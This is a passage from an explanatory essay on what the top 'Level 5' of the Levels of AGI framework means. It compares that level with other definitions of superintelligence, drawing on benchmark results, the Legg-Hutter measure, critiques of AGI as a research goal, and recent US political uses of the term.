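Huawei's entry was not a general system either. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes it as an agent built for competitions and able to use software for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing. Comparing it with Olympiad contestants would not meet Burnell and colleagues' condition that people and machines have the same tools, because the contestants work without such software.

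Open problems have no maximum score. Solving one means reaching a result that no human had, which is much better evidence of superhuman mathematics than a perfect Olympiad score. But everyone who first proves a theorem has done the same, and most of them are not the best mathematician in the world. A rating for mathematical research as a whole would have to count the problems that people solve and AI does not. A fairer test would fix a list of open problems in advance and compare how many of them AI and people solve in the same time.

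Progress in software has been rapid too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the leading model managed about five hours in January 2026, and that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

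But people can do long tasks well. METR's scale measures how much skilled human work a model can do, and a model could complete a 12-hour task without doing it better than the best programmer. The scale also becomes less precise when models complete nearly all the tasks. Cotra points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

For the November report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and it found weaknesses in work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers can design useful AI evaluations, even though most people could not, and a single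 person who does better than a system is enough to keep it below Level 5 on that task.

The way developers train models may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that developers find the method harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when results take a long time to emerge. Choosing a new research direction is one example.

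A few such weaknesses would not by themselves disqualify a system that had to pass only "most" tasks. But designing a study and judging an argument are part of a great many jobs, and on the floor reading, weakness at them counts against a general Level 5 rating however many theorems a model proves. These tasks are also hard to score, and few have a known human champion, so a general system might reach Level 5 some time before anyone could show that it had.

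## Is outperforming every human the same as superintelligence?

In the Levels of AGI framework, Morris and colleagues call any general system that outperforms every human (Level 5) an artificial superintelligence (ASI), even if it only narrowly beats the best human. Other definitions are stricter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom requires a system to outperform people by a large margin, and a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers requires it to outperform large organizations of experts. A system could therefore be an ASI under the framework and still perform worse than a well-run company.

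### Skills that no human has

Morris and colleagues also argue that an ASI may be able to do a wider range of tasks than systems at lower levels, because a system that can do what no person can do outperforms all humans by definition. Their examples include decoding thoughts, communicating with animals, and making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data.

The argument is valid, but it makes Level 5 very easy to reach on tasks that no human can do. If every human scores zero, a system that decodes one thought in a hundred correctly outperforms them all, though it would be nearly useless. Levels 2 to 4 are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, so they do not apply to a task that has no skilled adults, and a system that can do the task even slightly is rated Level 5.

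The three examples don't fit the argument equally well. People already make predictions, and some are good at it, so a system would have to beat the best forecasters, as with any other human skill. Shepherds already communicate with animals in a limited way when they direct their dogs by whistling. Decoding thoughts from brain signals is the clearest example of a non-human skill, but human researchers can do some of it with scanners and software. It counts as non-human only if people have to work without tools, and the framework doesn't specify whether they do.

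An ASI does not need skills that humans lack. A system that outperformed everyone at law, medicine, mathematics and nearly every other human cognitive task would qualify even if it could not understand whale song. One such skill is also not enough, since a system that could only translate whale song would be Superhuman Narrow AI. Even a large collection of these skills would not make a system an ASI unless the benchmark's designers included more of them than ordinary tasks.

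### How large a margin?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a 1998 essay, he used "the best human brains" as the comparison. His definition is about as broad as general Level 5, which also allows a few exceptions, but it requires a much bigger lead. A system that scored one point higher than the world's best person on every test would be an ASI under the framework but not under Bostrom's definition. He does not specify how big the lead must be, so his threshold is harder to test.

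There is still a case for the framework's lower bar. Nobody is the best in the world at more than a few things, so a system slightly better than the best person at everything would combine abilities no human has ever had together.

Genewein and colleagues go further, remarking that a system no better than expert level, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A person may be a first-rate tax lawyer or chemist, but nobody is first-rate in hundreds of fields. Such a system would be at Level 3 or 4 in the framework.

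### Outperforming an organization

Genewein and colleagues, however, set a much higher bar in their own definition of ASI. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote their June 2026 paper, had also worked on the 2023 framework. The paper defines an ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this concrete, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

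The group would be about as large as a specialized research field or a big corporation. If it had 20,000 members, it would put in 200,000 person-years of work. The ASI would have about a year to outperform the group.

One reason for such a high bar is that an ASI may itself be a collective. Companies already run many instances of the same language model at once, and a single ASI might consist of millions. Comparing ASI with a large group lets Genewein and colleagues avoid deciding where an individual system ends and a collective begins.

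Genewein and colleagues chose the technology of 2010 because better tools and textbooks let people do more, which raises any standard based on human performance. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. They judge that their imaginary group could not do this in ten years.

They also considered a definition that would let people use the system. It would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. They rejected this definition partly because the bar might be much higher still, and partly because it could suggest that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still have to direct it toward work they found worthwhile.

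A system that met the definition of Genewein and colleagues would also be at general Level 5 if the group and the individual humans had the same tools. Genewein and colleagues measure the group by the best result it could achieve, whether through teamwork or through its best member, and they allow it to recruit from all of humanity. But a biologist today can use AlphaFold, which nobody had in 2010, so a system could in principle beat the 2010 group at some task and still lose to one person with newer tools.

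Genewein returned to the subject in November 2026 with *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. It describes a continuum of general intelligence and four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Coordination matters especially for the higher bar, because it could combine systems that each outperform individuals into a collective that outperforms organizations.

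### OpenAI's fifth level

OpenAI's scale defines Level 5 differently, as AI that can do the work of an entire organization. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes the four levels below it, as the company had presented them to its employees: chatbots (Level 1), human-level problem solving (Level 2), agents that take actions (Level 3), and AI that aids invention (Level 4). OpenAI reportedly told employees that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, which it described as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.

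Goldman points out that neither AGI nor ASI appears on this ladder, although OpenAI had described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together. The ladder sorts systems by the kind of work they do, whereas the Levels of AGI sort them by how many people they outperform. A system could therefore reach Level 5 on either scale without reaching it on the other. Ordinary companies employ many people of median skill, so many copies of a Competent system might be able to do such a company's work. A system could also outperform every individual but coordinate its own copies poorly.

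| Standard | What the system must do | Compared with general Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expertise, in the remark by Genewein and colleagues | match experts across a broad set of tasks | lower |
| ASI, for Morris and colleagues | outperform every human at nearly every task | the same |
| Superintelligence, for Bostrom | greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains | higher, by an unspecified margin |
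| ASI, for Genewein and colleagues | outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts | higher, if tools are equal |
| OpenAI's Level 5, in Goldman | do the work of an organization | lower or higher, depending on the organization |
| ASI, as OpenAI has described it | be more intelligent than all humans put together | higher |

### An example: designing a chip

Suppose a company's 1,000 engineers can design a new processor in two years, which is 2,000 engineer-years of work. An AI system does every part of the job better than any of them and works 50 times as fast as their average. By itself, it would need 2,000 / 50 = 40 years. The company's best engineer, working alone at five times the average speed, would need 400. The system outperforms every individual engineer, but the company as a whole would finish 38 years sooner.

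The result changes if the system's owner can run copies. Twenty copies would match the company's two years, and 1,000 would finish in about two weeks, if the work could be divided perfectly. It can't be, because nobody can lay out a circuit before someone has decided what it should do, and a factory needs months to make test chips. Copies may also share a blind spot, just as a copy of KataGo would lose to the same trick as the original, while in a company of different people someone is more likely to notice the mistake. Whether the system beats the company therefore depends on how many copies count as one system and how well they work together, and Morris and colleagues do not address this.

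The example also shows a problem with comparing systems to individuals. If nobody could design a modern processor alone in a lifetime, then any system that finished one would outperform 100% of humans, by the same argument that Morris and colleagues make about decoding thoughts. It would be at Level 5 for this task even if its chip were worse than every chip on the market. For work that only teams can do, comparing the system to a team is more informative.

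AI already does parts of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and described the improvements as "expert-level". The same month, TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reported on a startup whose agents had designed a processor architecture that outperformed a conventional core. People chose 25 programs to test the designs and let the agents use ten of them for tuning. This test compared the agents' design with an existing product, whereas a contest with a chip company would give the company's engineers the same programs and goal.

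### Nothing above Level 5

The framework has no Level 6, so it cannot rank systems that outperform everyone. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at Level 5, although AlphaZero won their match. Chess players avoid this problem with Elo ratings, which depend on results against other players, human or machine. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

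AlphaZero's score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 50 points. The formula doesn't cap ratings at the human champion's level, so they can keep rising as programs improve. But the framework would assign Level 5 both to a general system slightly better than every person and to one that could outperform all the world's research laboratories combined.

Genewein and colleagues base their idea of a continuum on a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors, proposed in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is

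*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is a task, *V* is the agent's expected performance on the task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. In plain words, the score is a weighted average of how well the agent does at all possible computable tasks, and simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. A task with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, so the simpler task counts 128 times as much.

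This formula doesn't include a human score. A person, a Level 5 system and a much stronger system would all fall on one scale. The scale ends at AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score but that no computer could run. Genewein and colleagues use this continuum to justify fairly loose definitions. If intelligence has no natural steps, the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI matter less than the large distance between them.

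The main drawback is that nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no program can work out *K* for all of them. The score is also an average, so a system could make up for poor conversation with excellent performance on abstract puzzles. Its general level in the framework, by contrast, depends on its weaker tasks.

Many of the tasks in the sum would also interest no one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but someone would then have to choose the tasks, a problem the framework already has. They don't use the score to rate actual systems. Level 5 is much coarser, but testers can at least compare a system with people on a particular task.

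### Should AGI be a goal at all?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to organizing the field around AGI under any definition. One problem they describe is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. They think people disagree about "superintelligence" in similar ways. The two DeepMind definitions of ASI support this view, since they differ even though Legg and Dafoe co-authored both.

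Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticize definitions that present a choice of values as purely technical, such as the Legg-Hutter measure. Calling some abilities intelligence is partly a judgment about which abilities are desirable. The measure weights tasks by their simplicity, which looks neutral but is a choice of values. The critics also describe a "generality debt" that builds up when researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it should be good for. Level 5 is open to this criticism because the framework defines its top rating before anyone has agreed on the tasks.

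They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and that more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

Morris and colleagues argue that shared levels would help people compare models, assess risks, write clear criteria for regulation and explain how far AI has progressed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They credit the framework with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and say that common standards could make values explicit if they focused on specific risks. They cannot rule out that better definitions would solve some of the problems, but they argue that adopting a single goal would still conflict with pursuing many, and that words like "intelligence" and "generality" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

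Their objection is stronger against treating Level 5 as a goal than against using it as a description. A regulator could use the levels without wanting anyone to build an ASI, just as doctors measure blood pressure without wanting it to be as high as possible. Still, the framework's title refers to "the path to AGI", and a numbered scale with an empty top cell gives companies an obvious goal to compete for.

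### "Superintelligence" in law and politics

In American politics, the word "superintelligence" now covers much more than general Level 5. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and also systems that have certain "precursor" traits but are not yet superintelligent. Reason magazine made a stronger claim in the headline of its 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

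The White House uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term therefore covers even Siri, which Morris and colleagues put at Level 2 for a narrow set of tasks.
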